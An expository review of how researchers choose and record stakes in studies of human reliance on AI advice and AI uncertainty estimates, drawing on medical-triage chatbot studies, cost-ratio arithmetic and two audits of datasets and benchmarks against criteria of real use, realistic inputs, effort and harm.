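# Choosing and recording stakes in studies of human reliance on AI and of AI uncertainty

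## What stakes are and why they matter in studies of AI advice

The stakes of a decision are what someone gains or loses depending on whether the decision is right or wrong. Researchers who study AI advice give people a task, show them an AI system's recommendation, and look at whether they follow it when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Stakes have become a methodological concern in this research because people in a laboratory usually lose little if they make a mistake, while people who act on the same advice in a hospital or at home may lose a great deal and may treat the advice differently.

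People now ask chatbots whether a symptom needs urgent care. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health-policy organisation, 32% of adults reported using AI chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of these users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which cites the poll, tests how well chatbots do triage, which means judging what care a patient needs and how soon. A chatbot's advice can be not urgent enough (under-triage), which may delay care in an emergency, or too urgent (over-triage), which may send people to a hospital unnecessarily.

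### Reliance and uncertainty estimates

Relying on an AI system means acting on its advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes two participants who sent a chatbot very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The chatbot advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. Someone who follows the advice to lie down over-relies, because overreliance means accepting wrong advice. Researchers usually express overreliance as a share of the cases in which the advice is wrong. Someone advised to seek emergency care who stays at home under-relies. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

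These definitions allow overreliance to be counted in different ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two main methods. Some researchers count every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance. Others ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and exclude cases where the two already match. For example, a man may already plan to stay at home when a chatbot wrongly advises him to do so. If he stays at home, the first method counts this as overreliance, while the second excludes his case. A reported rate can also rest on very few people. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study in which 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the advice. Only 10 of the 126 assessments were over-triaged, so the 60% is six people,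 and they may not have acted on their intention.

An uncertainty estimate is a number or phrase for how likely an AI output is to be correct, such as "80% sure" or "low confidence". It helps only if it tends to be lower when the output is wrong. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave the chatbots 112 written psychiatric cases and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. Of the 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that a chatbot placed in a less urgent class. A reader could not have used the ratings to identify the dangerous answers. Yet some people do rely on such signals. One participant in the study by Bean and colleagues explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

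### Whose stakes

That study also shows how many things the word "stakes" can mean. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them medical scripts to act out. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. About three quarters could consult a 2024 chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+).

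*Represented stakes* are the consequences in the real setting that the task stands for, where a wrong choice could kill the student. *Described stakes* are consequences that participants hear or read about but that do not occur. Here, participants read about the headache and had to imagine it as their own. The *participant's stakes* are what the person in the study gains or loses, usually money. Bean and colleagues paid each participant a fixed £2.25, so a wrong answer put nothing at risk, and even a bonus on that scale would put very little at risk. The study's represented stakes are therefore about as high as they could be, while its participant's stakes are close to zero. Bean and colleagues chose written cases to limit the risk to participants, and they acknowledge that the design leaves out the urgency and stress of a person with life-threatening symptoms.

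Other combinations are just as easy to build. A researcher could pay £100 for each correct answer to a puzzle, which would give participants a lot to lose on a task that represents almost nothing outside the study. Participants can also care about something other than money. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, recalls a laboratory game whose players drew up their own leaderboard and then asked to play again, unpaid, to climb it. *In AI We Trust?* (2019), by contrast, varied only the description. Each participant read one lower-stakes scenario and one higher-stakes scenario and rated the decision process in each. One lower-stakes scenario described a chef planning meals with the help of an AI model. The participants' own stakes stayed the same whichever scenarios they read. When researchers test chatbots on written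 cases without human users, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did, only the represented stakes remain.

### The size of a loss and the imbalance between errors

Stakes can be large or small, and they can also be lopsided, with one kind of error doing more harm than another. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. For emergencies, 33 of 64 answers (51.6%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. For non-urgent cases, 83 of 128 answers (64.8%) recommended more care than the patient needed, mostly a scheduled doctor's visit and never an emergency department. The second rate is higher, but Ramaswamy and colleagues single out the missed emergencies as the most concerning result, because a missed emergency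 can kill the patient, while recommending too much care mainly leads to unnecessary appointments.

The 51.6% figure calls for caution because all 64 answers came from four case descriptions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, but not ChatGPT Health, on the same four descriptions. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format, which forces a choice among four letters, and 50% of the time in free text. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage still recommended care on the same day.

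The imbalance between errors has an exact consequence for what a person should do. Let p be the probability of an emergency, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (going to hospital without an emergency) and C_FN the cost of a miss (staying at home with one). Suppose that right decisions cost nothing. Going to hospital is a mistake only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Staying at home is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Going is the cheaper choice when

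(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule: act when

p > c, where c = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The quantity c is the cost ratio. If the two errors cost the same, c is 0.5 and one should act on whatever is more likely. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, c = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and going to hospital is the better choice once the chance of an emergency exceeds 10%. Right decisions often have costs too, such as a night in hospital for a real emergency. C_FP and C_FN then stand for the extra cost of the wrong action over the right one in the same circumstances, and the same rule holds.

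This is a problem for the usual idea of appropriate reliance. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient "not urgent, 80% sure", the figure is accurate, and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The chance of an emergency is then 0.2, which is above the 0.1 threshold for going to hospital, so the patient should go even though the advice is probably right. Over 100 such cases, going every time produces 80 false alarms, a loss of 80 units, while staying at home every time produces 20 misses, a loss of 180. A researcher who scores reliance case by case would record 80 instances of under-reliance for the patient who always went, although that choice led to the smaller loss. Researchers therefore can't judge whether people follow advice "when they should" until they specify how bad each kind of error is.

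The same goes for judging the chatbots. Of the 786 wrong answers that Weilnhammer and colleagues recorded, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent, and the other 23 were missed emergencies. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the 23 misses weigh as much as 207 false alarms, still far below 763. The two sides balance only if a miss is about 33 times as bad, which corresponds to a c of roughly 0.03. This calculation is rough because it treats every over-urgent answer as equally bad, and because a quarter of the written cases were emergencies, probably a much larger share than in ordinary use.

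Raising both costs in proportion leaves the threshold for acting unchanged, but it can make people check advice more carefully because checking becomes more valuable. A false alarm at £1 and a miss at £9 give a cost ratio of 0.1, and so do £1,000 and £9,000. At p = 0.05, the better choice in both cases is not to act, with an expected cost of £0.45 for the small sums and £450 for the large ones. Someone who could settle the matter for certain with ten minutes of reading, and who values that time at £2, should do the reading only in the large case. An experimenter who raises only the penalty for a miss changes both the size of the stakes and the imbalance between the two costs, which makes it hard to know which caused any change in behaviour.

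### Declining to answer

Many decisions allow a person or a model to decline: to answer "I don't know", or to pass the case on to someone else. Suppose that a right answer gains G, a wrong answer loses L, and declining brings neither gain nor loss. Here p is the probability that the answer is correct. Answering is worth p × G − (1 − p) × L on average, and this is more than zero when p × (G + L) > L. So one should answer when

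p > L / (L + G).

With equal gain and loss, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, it is 0.9. If wrong answers lose nothing, the threshold is zero, and anyone who wants a high score should guess every time. The formula has the same form as the cost ratio, with the wrong answer replacing the false alarm and the gain forgone by declining replacing the miss. Declining can also carry a loss d, such as the fee and delay of a second opinion, which lowers the threshold to (L − d) / (L + G).

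Both rules assume a person who cares about the average outcome and has accurate probabilities, meaning that about 80 of every 100 outputs marked "80% sure" are correct. Someone who dreads a rare catastrophe out of proportion to its average harm will go to hospital sooner than c implies.

### Why trust research asks for vulnerability

The thresholds concern what people should do with advice. Stakes also matter because, according to research on trust, a study without them may fail to measure trust at all. The standard reference, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), reviews how people come to use machines too much or too little. Its cases include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system ran the ship aground, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits.

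Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions matter because people have no need to trust a machine if they already know what it will do, and they do not depend on it if they lose nothing when it fails. Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust guides reliance, but so do other factors, such as a lack of time or the effort of switching the machine on. People can therefore rely on a system without trusting it, so recording only that participants accepted the advice does not show why they accepted it.

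Jacovi and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from the definition that researchers should study trust only in uses that involve both real vulnerability and considerable human effort. By their rough classification, only two or three of the tasks in ERASER, a collection of language tasks, meet both conditions. Miller, a co-author, later added that participants must know about the risk they run. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments in the field, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn more cautiously that a low-stakes task may not create the vulnerability that a study of trust needs, and that findings on reliance from low-risk tasks may not carry over to high-risk ones without further research.

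Researchers tend to apply this argument to represented stakes, but vulnerability in Lee and See's sense belongs to the person who trusts, so in an experiment it depends on the participant's stakes. Lai and colleagues, for example, rank represented stakes when they sort tasks by field, with law, medicine, education and finance mostly high and leisure and invented tasks mostly low. A volunteer who predicts from a court file whether a defendant will reoffend is doing a high-stakes task by this sorting, but may lose nothing by being wrong. Lai and colleagues see part of this problem and call the field's focus on high-stakes domains worrisome where a study's participants and consequences do not match those in reality.

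The argument also rests on definitions. It establishes that a study without risk is not a study of trust, but not whether people with more to lose behave differently, or how much they must stand to lose before they do. Miller thinks a small bonus is enough for a start, and points to earlier experiments in which stakes of a dollar changed how people played economic games online. He does not claim that losing such a bonus resembles the risk of an invasive medical treatment, and he warns against treating results from low-stakes laboratory studies as evidence that a system deserves trust in high-stakes decisions.

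## A checklist for choosing language tasks

When researchers pick the questions for an experiment, they also pick its represented stakes, often without treating them as a choice. They can use quiz questions, film reviews or contracts to test whether people follow AI advice, but the stakes differ. A mistake about a contract can lead to a lawsuit, which is much more serious than wasting an evening on a bad film.

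Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues drew up a checklist for choosing language tasks in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024). They study explanations, such as highlighted words in a document, that accompany a model's answer and should help people notice when it is wrong. They wanted to test explanations on people doing realistic work, so they examined 53 English-language datasets (collections of examples with reference answers) from a website for research on explanations. In June 2025, *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues) applied the checklist to the benchmarks researchers use to test uncertainty estimates for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

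### The four criteria

The criteria are real use, realistic inputs, effort and harm. Real use means that people outside the laboratory want the model's output and act on it. CommonsenseQA, one of the most popular datasets in this research, fails this criterion because people don't need a model to answer its questions, such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal.

A task has realistic inputs if the model receives only what it would have in practice. In the dataset PubHealth, a model judges a health claim after reading a professional fact-checker's report on that claim, but people want help with new claims, for which no such report exists.

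Effort means that the task takes people notable work or that they do it badly. The laptop reviews in one dataset average 15 words. Readers can see for themselves whether such a review is positive, so they never rely on a model.

Harm means that something undesirable may happen, though not with certainty, when people work on the task with a model.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues treat the first three as requirements because a study that lacks any of them does not measure reliance as it occurs outside the laboratory. If nobody wants the output, there is no real behaviour to learn about. If the model can read a fact-checker's verdict, participants see better advice than any real user would get. If participants already know the answer, their agreement with the model does not show that they followed it.

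The harm criterion is necessary only for studies of trust. People can rely on a model when nothing is at risk, but they cannot trust it in the sense defined in a paper by Jacovi and colleagues (Ana Marasović co-wrote both that paper and the checklist). Researchers studying reliance should still choose the riskier datasets among those that meet the three requirements, because overreliance and under-reliance do more damage in riskier situations and because researchers often cite such situations to justify work on explanations.

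This division is too simple if one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Researchers studying reliance then need to know the relative harm of the two errors to judge whether rejecting advice was a mistake.

### What the two audits found

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used input length to estimate effort so that they could apply the effort criterion to dozens of datasets. They counted a dataset as easy if its inputs averaged no more than 272 words, about a minute's reading, unless published results showed that people did the task badly. They acknowledge that a short maths problem can be hard, and that a keyword search can make a long document easy.

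For harm, they wrote down who could suffer, what could happen, how likely it was and how bad it could be. They considered both the person who acts on the output, such as a doctor, and the person the decision concerns, such as a patient. They estimated the likelihood from how well the best existing model performed and judged the worst-case severity themselves. They then rated the risk as low, moderate or high.

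Of the 53 datasets, 30 had a real use and realistic inputs, 25 met the effort criterion, and 17 met all three requirements. Eleven of these 17 involved only benign consequences, and the other six carried more risk. Two of the six, LIAR-RAW and RAWFC, pair public claims with news reports and other material about those claims, and a wrong verdict could defame somebody. Both datasets contained damaged text, though, and when one of the authors read 100 entries from LIAR-RAW, only 38 were acceptable.

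That left four datasets to recommend:

- EvidenceInference v2 asks whether one medical treatment raises, lowers or does not change an outcome compared with another. A clinician who acts on a wrong answer could injure a patient.
- SciFact-Open asks whether research abstracts support or contradict a scientific claim. Wrong answers could again reach patients through clinicians, or lead researchers to publish false results.
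- ContractNLI asks whether a statement follows from a contract, contradicts it or is absent from it. A wrong answer could expose a business to damages.
- The Indian Legal Documents Corpus asks whether the Supreme Court of India should accept or reject a claim. A wrong answer could deprive somebody of a justified claim.

The model should also be good enough to be worth consulting, but not so good that it could work without supervision. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues trained Flan-T5-3B, a fairly small language model, on each of the four datasets. For EvidenceInference, they added a search step because a clinician would first have to find the relevant article. The search found the right article for only 3% of the questions, and they advised against experiments with people on this task until a stronger model was available. That left three of the 53 datasets ready for a high-stakes study in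 2024.

Devic and colleagues started from 40 papers that propose uncertainty estimates with the stated aim of helping users make decisions. They examined the 22 benchmarks that appeared in at least two of these papers. Six had a real use, and five of those also had realistic inputs. Nine met the effort criterion, and none met the harm criterion. Only Natural Questions and NQ-Open, which both consist of real Google searches, met the other three requirements.

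| | Explanation datasets, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues | Uncertainty benchmarks, Devic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 53 | 22 |
| Real use | no separate count | 6 |
| Real use and realistic inputs | 30 | 5 |
| Effort | 25 | 9 |
| All three requirements | 17 | 2 |
| All three, and harm | 6 (4 with usable text) | 0 |

The zero applies only to popular benchmarks as of mid-2025. The 40 papers came from two surveys published in 2024, and the count excluded benchmarks that only one paper used, such as the medical question sets MedQUAD and PubMedQA. Those two might not have passed, but researchers looking for riskier tasks may well find some among the less popular benchmarks.

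### How far the benchmarks are from ordinary use

Devic and colleagues call this problem low ecological validity, meaning that results on these benchmarks are unlikely to carry over to real settings. Beyond the checklist, they also note that 17 of the 22 benchmarks test factual questions or common sense, whereas only 6.3% of requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, are factual questions. Fifteen of the 22 offer a fixed set of answers, which real users rarely do. The right answer is always in that set, so these benchmarks never test whether a model can detect that every option is wrong.

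Nearly all the benchmarks also assume a single correct answer, and only AmbigQA deliberately includes questions that can have several. Many grave decisions have to be made without a clear answer. In an emergency department, for example, a clinician may have to choose a treatment when the patient's records don't settle what is wrong. The best possible estimate of confidence in a diagnosis might then be 60%, however much the model knows. A researcher who uses only questions with one agreed answer cannot find out whether a model would report that 60% correctly.

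### Five datasets, step by step

TriviaQA consists of niche trivia questions. Devic and colleagues say it has no real use, because the only people who would ask such questions without knowing the answers are quiz contestants, and the rules would forbid them to consult a language model. The questions may well be hard, but the other criteria hardly matter if the task has no real use. The stakes would also be low, since the worst outcome of using a model in a quiz would be losing.

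GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, is among the most popular benchmarks for uncertainty estimates. It fails on effort because most users can solve the problems easily, though a nine-year-old with homework may find them very hard. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues considered pupils when they audited similar school science questions and still found no real use, reasoning that practice exams come with solutions. A wrong answer in homework would also do little harm.

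Natural Questions satisfies much more of the checklist. People typed the questions into Google, so both the use and the inputs are real. The task is to find the answer in a Wikipedia article, and the articles average about 5,200 words, far above the 272-word limit for an easy task. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues rated the risk of harm as low. They judged that a wrong answer is moderately likely and could spread misinformation, but that the harm would be minor because the questions do not concern critical matters such as health or law. Their rating covers the whole dataset, and any searches about drug doses would deserve a different one.

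MedMCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The subject is serious, and most people would find the questions difficult. But candidates are not allowed to use a chatbot during the exam, and they can look up the solutions when practising. The inputs are also unrealistic, because patients do not arrive with four possible diagnoses, one of which is certain to be right. The benchmark also fails on harm, because nobody treats a patient based on the answers.

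ContractNLI is the only one of the five to meet all four criteria. Each example pairs a non-disclosure agreement, in which a company promises to keep another's information secret, with a short statement such as "Receiving Party may create a copy of some Confidential Information in some circumstances." People review such agreements in practice, and these average 1,631 words. The task takes effort mostly because the reading takes time. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked five people with legal training to judge a statement about a long agreement without AI, and four succeeded. The researchers expected AI predictions not to help people with unlimited time, so they gave participants in the main experiment seven minutes per statement. Mistakes could also cause harm, because a company that wrongly believes it may copy a document could be sued for breach of contract.

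Even a dataset that passes may contain wrong reference answers. In a second experiment with ContractNLI, participants saw only examples that the model had got wrong according to the dataset. Participants scored so badly that one author reread 29 of the examples and changed the reference answer in 11 of them. This raised the participants' score on the 29 from 34.9 to 79.4 out of 100, and the model's from 0 to 27.3. The author changed an answer only when a participant's reasoning supported the change, so the procedure could hardly have lowered the participants' score. Still, the result suggests that some of the apparent overreliance on the model in this dataset could be agreement with correct advice. Difficult legal texts give a task high represented stakes, but they also make it harder to establish which answers are correct.

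### The dispute over exam questions

Some would call MedMCQA a high-stakes task. Lai and colleagues sorted tasks by field and ranked medicine as mostly high-stakes, so their scheme would put a question about a fatal disease in the top group regardless of how anyone uses the answer. Exam questions are also practical because they are plentiful, hard for laypeople and easy to score.

Researchers have also used multiple-choice exams to study reliance. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports an experiment in which 181 people took one with help from a small language model, Mistral 7B Instruct. Participants saw the model's answer to each question with an uncertainty estimate, and used the size of the estimate to help decide whether to adopt the answer. This is useful evidence that people pay attention to such estimates, though the paper calls it preliminary.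 The experiment cannot show how people would use the estimates if a patient's health depended on the decision.

Exam questions are a good way to test whether a model has knowledge that patients may one day need. They are less suited to studying reliance, which concerns what people do with an answer, because they do not specify who is asking or what that person will do next. For example, an exam candidate who does not know which of four drugs is unsafe in pregnancy loses a mark, but the same gap in a model's knowledge could harm a child if a pregnant woman asks the model whether she can take the tablets in her cupboard.

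Exam questions can therefore be rated harmless simply because they have no real use. When Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues audited MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from US history to law, they found no realistic application and for that reason alone recorded that it could do no harm. If Devic and colleagues reasoned in the same way, 16 of their 22 benchmarks failed on harm before anyone considered the consequences of a wrong answer. The zero in their audit would then mostly repeat the finding that few benchmarks have a real use, and only the other six benchmarks would provide a separate test of the stakes.

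### Why a yes or no is not enough

Taken literally, nearly every task with a real use meets the harm criterion. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, for example, list the hazard of buying a beer one does not like, which counts as an undesirable event. They avoid this problem by grading the risk and passing only datasets above the lowest grade. Devic and colleagues keep the phrase "undesirable event" in the criterion but describe it as "high-stakes" when they report the result. Natural Questions meets the criterion as worded, because a wrong answer can spread misinformation, but it does not fit the "high-stakes" description.

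A grade of low, moderate or high is better, but it combines severity with likelihood, and likelihood changes with the model. The audit rated errors on ContractNLI as highly likely because an earlier model had scored only 35.7 out of 100 at recognising statements that contradict a contract. Flan-T5-3B, which Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues trained for the same paper, scored 75.0. Their method should now give a lower likelihood, although a lawsuit costs as much as before. They say that researchers must keep reassessing model performance and that newer models might make some of the four datasets less suitable. Anyone who uses the 2024 ratings today would have to reassess the likelihood of errors.

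A mark or a grade also doesn't show how much worse one error is than another. Suppose an agreement does not mention copying. A lawyer who reports that it permits copies may cause a breach of contract, while one who reports that it forbids them may only cause a needless request for permission. The cost ratio for acting on the statement depends on how these two losses compare, which the label "high risk" does not show.

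### Whose harm counts

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues' harm criterion includes harm to the user and to other people. Devic and colleagues restated it more narrowly, referring to tasks in which "the user is vulnerable". Both versions give the same result when someone asks a chatbot about their own chest pain, but they differ when a professional decides on behalf of someone else. In the Indian court dataset, the parties to the case can lose a justified claim or face a wrongful accusation, while the official who consulted the model may lose nothing. Read strictly, the narrower version could exclude court judgments, and it would include many medical tasks only because a doctor who makes a mistake may also suffer professionally.

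The narrower version fits research on trust, because Lee and See's definition requires the person who trusts to be vulnerable. The broader version is a better guide to how much a mistake matters, and it seems more useful for choosing a dataset, since represented stakes include losses to anyone. Neither version concerns what participants in the study stand to lose. In the experiments of Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, participants reviewed contracts for fictional clients, and in several conditions they received written feedback about the supposed consequences of their answers. The researchers defend such simulations because they expect imagined risk in a risky task to be more informative than a task without risk, but they did not test this.

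### Would two annotators agree?

Devic and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed on the marks, and Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues concede that their judgements of severity are subjective and open to disagreement. The two audits overlap enough for a rough comparison. Devic and colleagues cite StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning over Wikipedia, as a benchmark without a real use, but Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave it one, searching for information. Devic and colleagues also dismissed TriviaQA because quiz contestants may not use a language model, whereas Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues accepted a quiz dataset because people might one day play in partnership with a machine.

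Both disagreements concern real use, which should be easier to judge than the severity of a hypothetical injury, so the harm marks are probably even less reliable, at least in borderline cases. Two annotators would surely agree that a wrong medical treatment is worse than a bad beer, but they might disagree about hate-speech detection, where a missed attack can damage someone's mental health and the audit's only description of the risk is that it "can be moderate".

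When they were unsure, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues chose the higher rating to avoid excluding a dataset unfairly. Their low count is more convincing because even this lenient rule put only six of the 17 datasets above low risk. A stricter judge might recommend fewer than four.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) used a more careful procedure in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Two annotators independently classified each paper in the survey. A language model proposed a resolution when they disagreed, and a third annotator made the final decision. The survey classified research methods rather than harms, but the same steps would work for a stakes audit and would yield an agreement rate that others could check.

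### Objections and later work

Devic and colleagues answer two objections to their position. One is that simple benchmarks lay the groundwork and complex evaluations can come later. They reply that relying on simple tests for too long may lead a field in the wrong direction, and they cite research on explanations as an example. That research was largely technical at first and turned to studying users only after experiments had shown that explanations sometimes make people's decisions worse.

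The other objection is that experiments with people are expensive and would slow research down. Devic and colleagues reply that deploying systems users do not trust costs more in the long run. Their example is a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the health-software company Epic. It performed poorly in practice, and clinicians and nurses trusted it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. The case shows that a poor tool can lose its users' trust, but it does not establish that a more realistic benchmark would have prevented the failure.

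The objection about cost applies more strongly to experiments with people than to the checklist. A researcher can test an uncertainty estimate on ContractNLI instead of TriviaQA without recruiting anyone. The inputs are longer and some reference answers need checking, but neither is a reason to stay with trivia. For experiments, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest a compromise with three tiers: benchmarks without people for cheap screening, simulated users for improving a design, and real participants for systems close to deployment. They warn that simulated users probably show less bias, fatigue and emotion than real ones. Their proposed measures include accuracy, mental effort and appropriate reliance, but do not separately cover the harm a wrong decision would cause, so a researcher who followed the proposal would still need something like the harm criterion to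 choose the task.

Some research since the audit still uses the familiar material. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (August 2025) tests whether a model's uncertainty matches its accuracy on MMLU, and proposes studying open-ended questions in later work. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) addresses one of the complaints by studying long written answers, but its questions are still scientific. These two examples cannot show whether the proportions have changed since 2025.

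The survey by Lin and colleagues supports the impression that the field moves slowly. They write that most work on uncertainty still concerns single questions and answers, although people increasingly use language models as agents, which plan a task, operate other software and carry out many steps. The checklist's real-use criterion assumes that a person receives an output and then acts on it, but an agent may act before the person does. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent can make an irreversible mistake early, and an uncertainty estimate attached to the final result then comes too late. They also found, in runs of up to 50 steps, that averaging over a whole run can hide overconfidence in its later stages. For agents, someone would have to judge the harm of each action separately, because a single task can include both reading a web page and deleting a file.

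Other recent studies come closer to meeting the harm criterion. For example, Weilnhammer and colleagues used psychiatric cases that include emergencies in which a wrong answer to a real person could result in a death.

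## Medical tasks in which no patient can be hurt

A task can meet all four checklist criteria and still be impossible to run as an experiment. To test whether a nurse would notice a dangerous mistake by an AI system, a researcher has to show her one, and it would be unethical to do that knowingly while she is treating a real patient. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the records of past patients, an invented disease, or medical questions that participants have no personal reason to ask. These protect patients, but each leaves out a different part of the real decision.

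### Records of past patients

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods used old intensive-care records. They describe it for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten cases. An AI early-warning tool estimated how likely each patient was to need emergency attention. Depending on the set-up, participants saw no AI output, the tool's percentage, a display of vital signs on which the AI had marked the relevant data, or both the percentage and the marked display. They then rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant giving high ratings to patients who had emergencies and low ratings to the rest.

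The researchers call their method Joint Activity Testing. It requires cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly, with separate results for each kind, because an average gain can hide rare but severe failures. Participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases than they were without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A loss of 100% presumably means that their ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger loss that they were more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies. Misleading predictions also made participants worse at routine cases that they judged easily without AI. Marking the relevant data as well as showing the AI's percentage made no significant difference.

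Further analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that neither laziness nor a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI explains the errors. If so, higher stakes might not help much, since people who try harder still need some way to recognise a bad prediction. But nobody's care depended on the ratings, so the study can't show how closely the same people would have examined a patient in their care. Participants also only gave ratings, whereas a nurse on a ward has to decide whether to leave one patient for another, and the study can't show how worried she must be about the second patient before she goes.

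About 97% of the participants were students, and experience may matter. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, and the AI marked some where there were none. Inexperienced readers called the scans with these false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both with and without AI. AI mistakes might therefore reduce experienced nurses' performance less than they reduced the students', although according to the commentary in AI Frontiers, years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from an AI mistake.

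### An invented disease

Nurses are hard to recruit in large numbers, and laypeople cannot interpret intensive-care records. *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?* (Johnson, 2025) avoids both problems by using BLOCKIES, software that generates pictures of imaginary animals built from blocks. Participants study an animal's X-ray and decide whether it has "osteocuboid degeneration", an invented bone disease. An animal is sick if it has at least two of four symptoms, such as a strongly bent spine or stretched arms. The rule is easy to learn but hard to apply, partly because healthy animals can have one symptom.

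Researchers can set how often each trait occurs and how severe the symptoms are, build misleading patterns into the images, and vary the kind of AI help. The AI is a real image-recognition model that Johnson trained on 40,000 of the images. It was right on 90% of ordinary test images but on only 69% of images with more extreme body positions, much as a hospital's model may do worse on patients unlike those in its training data. Johnson took the 40 test cases from the harder images, and the model was wrong on 12 of them.

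Nobody outside a laboratory needs this diagnosis, so BLOCKIES lacks a real use, and the stakes have to come from a story and a bonus. Johnson told the high-stakes group that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, costly and very distressing for misdiagnosed animals. The low-stakes group read about a mild condition with a simple treatment. On top of a fixed £5, the high-stakes group could earn up to £4.50 and the low-stakes group up to £1.50. The high-stakes group also saw reminders of the consequences and the bonus while working. (At the end, Johnson offered everyone the full £4.50.)

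The evidence is mixed on whether participants took the high-stakes version more seriously. With AI advice, the high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis than the other group, which Johnson interprets as greater effort. But in an earlier round without AI, the two groups took about equally long. Both groups gave the importance of accuracy a median rating of 5, though if 5 was the highest possible answer, the question could hardly have shown a difference.

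The high-stakes group took longer but was no more accurate. Contrary to Johnson's prediction, it also overruled fewer of the AI's 12 wrong recommendations. This is more surprising given the bonus rules, which gave the high-stakes group more reason to look for the AI's mistakes. Someone who copied every recommendation would have been right on 70% of the X-rays. That was enough for part of the bonus in the low-stakes group, where payments began above 60%, but not in the high-stakes group, where they began at 75%.

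The result is fragile because only 52 people remained in the analysis, and this was the only one of four performance measures on which the groups differed significantly. The story, the reminders, the size of the bonus and the accuracy needed to earn it also changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

### Medical questions that are not one's own

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to ordinary life, searching for health information. They gave 404 US participants eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer from memory. Participants could consult any source, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, "AI system A". These were lightly edited answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

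In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but..."). Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. This let them compare reactions to the same answer with and without a hedge.

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
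|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. The people who never saw the AI still did best.

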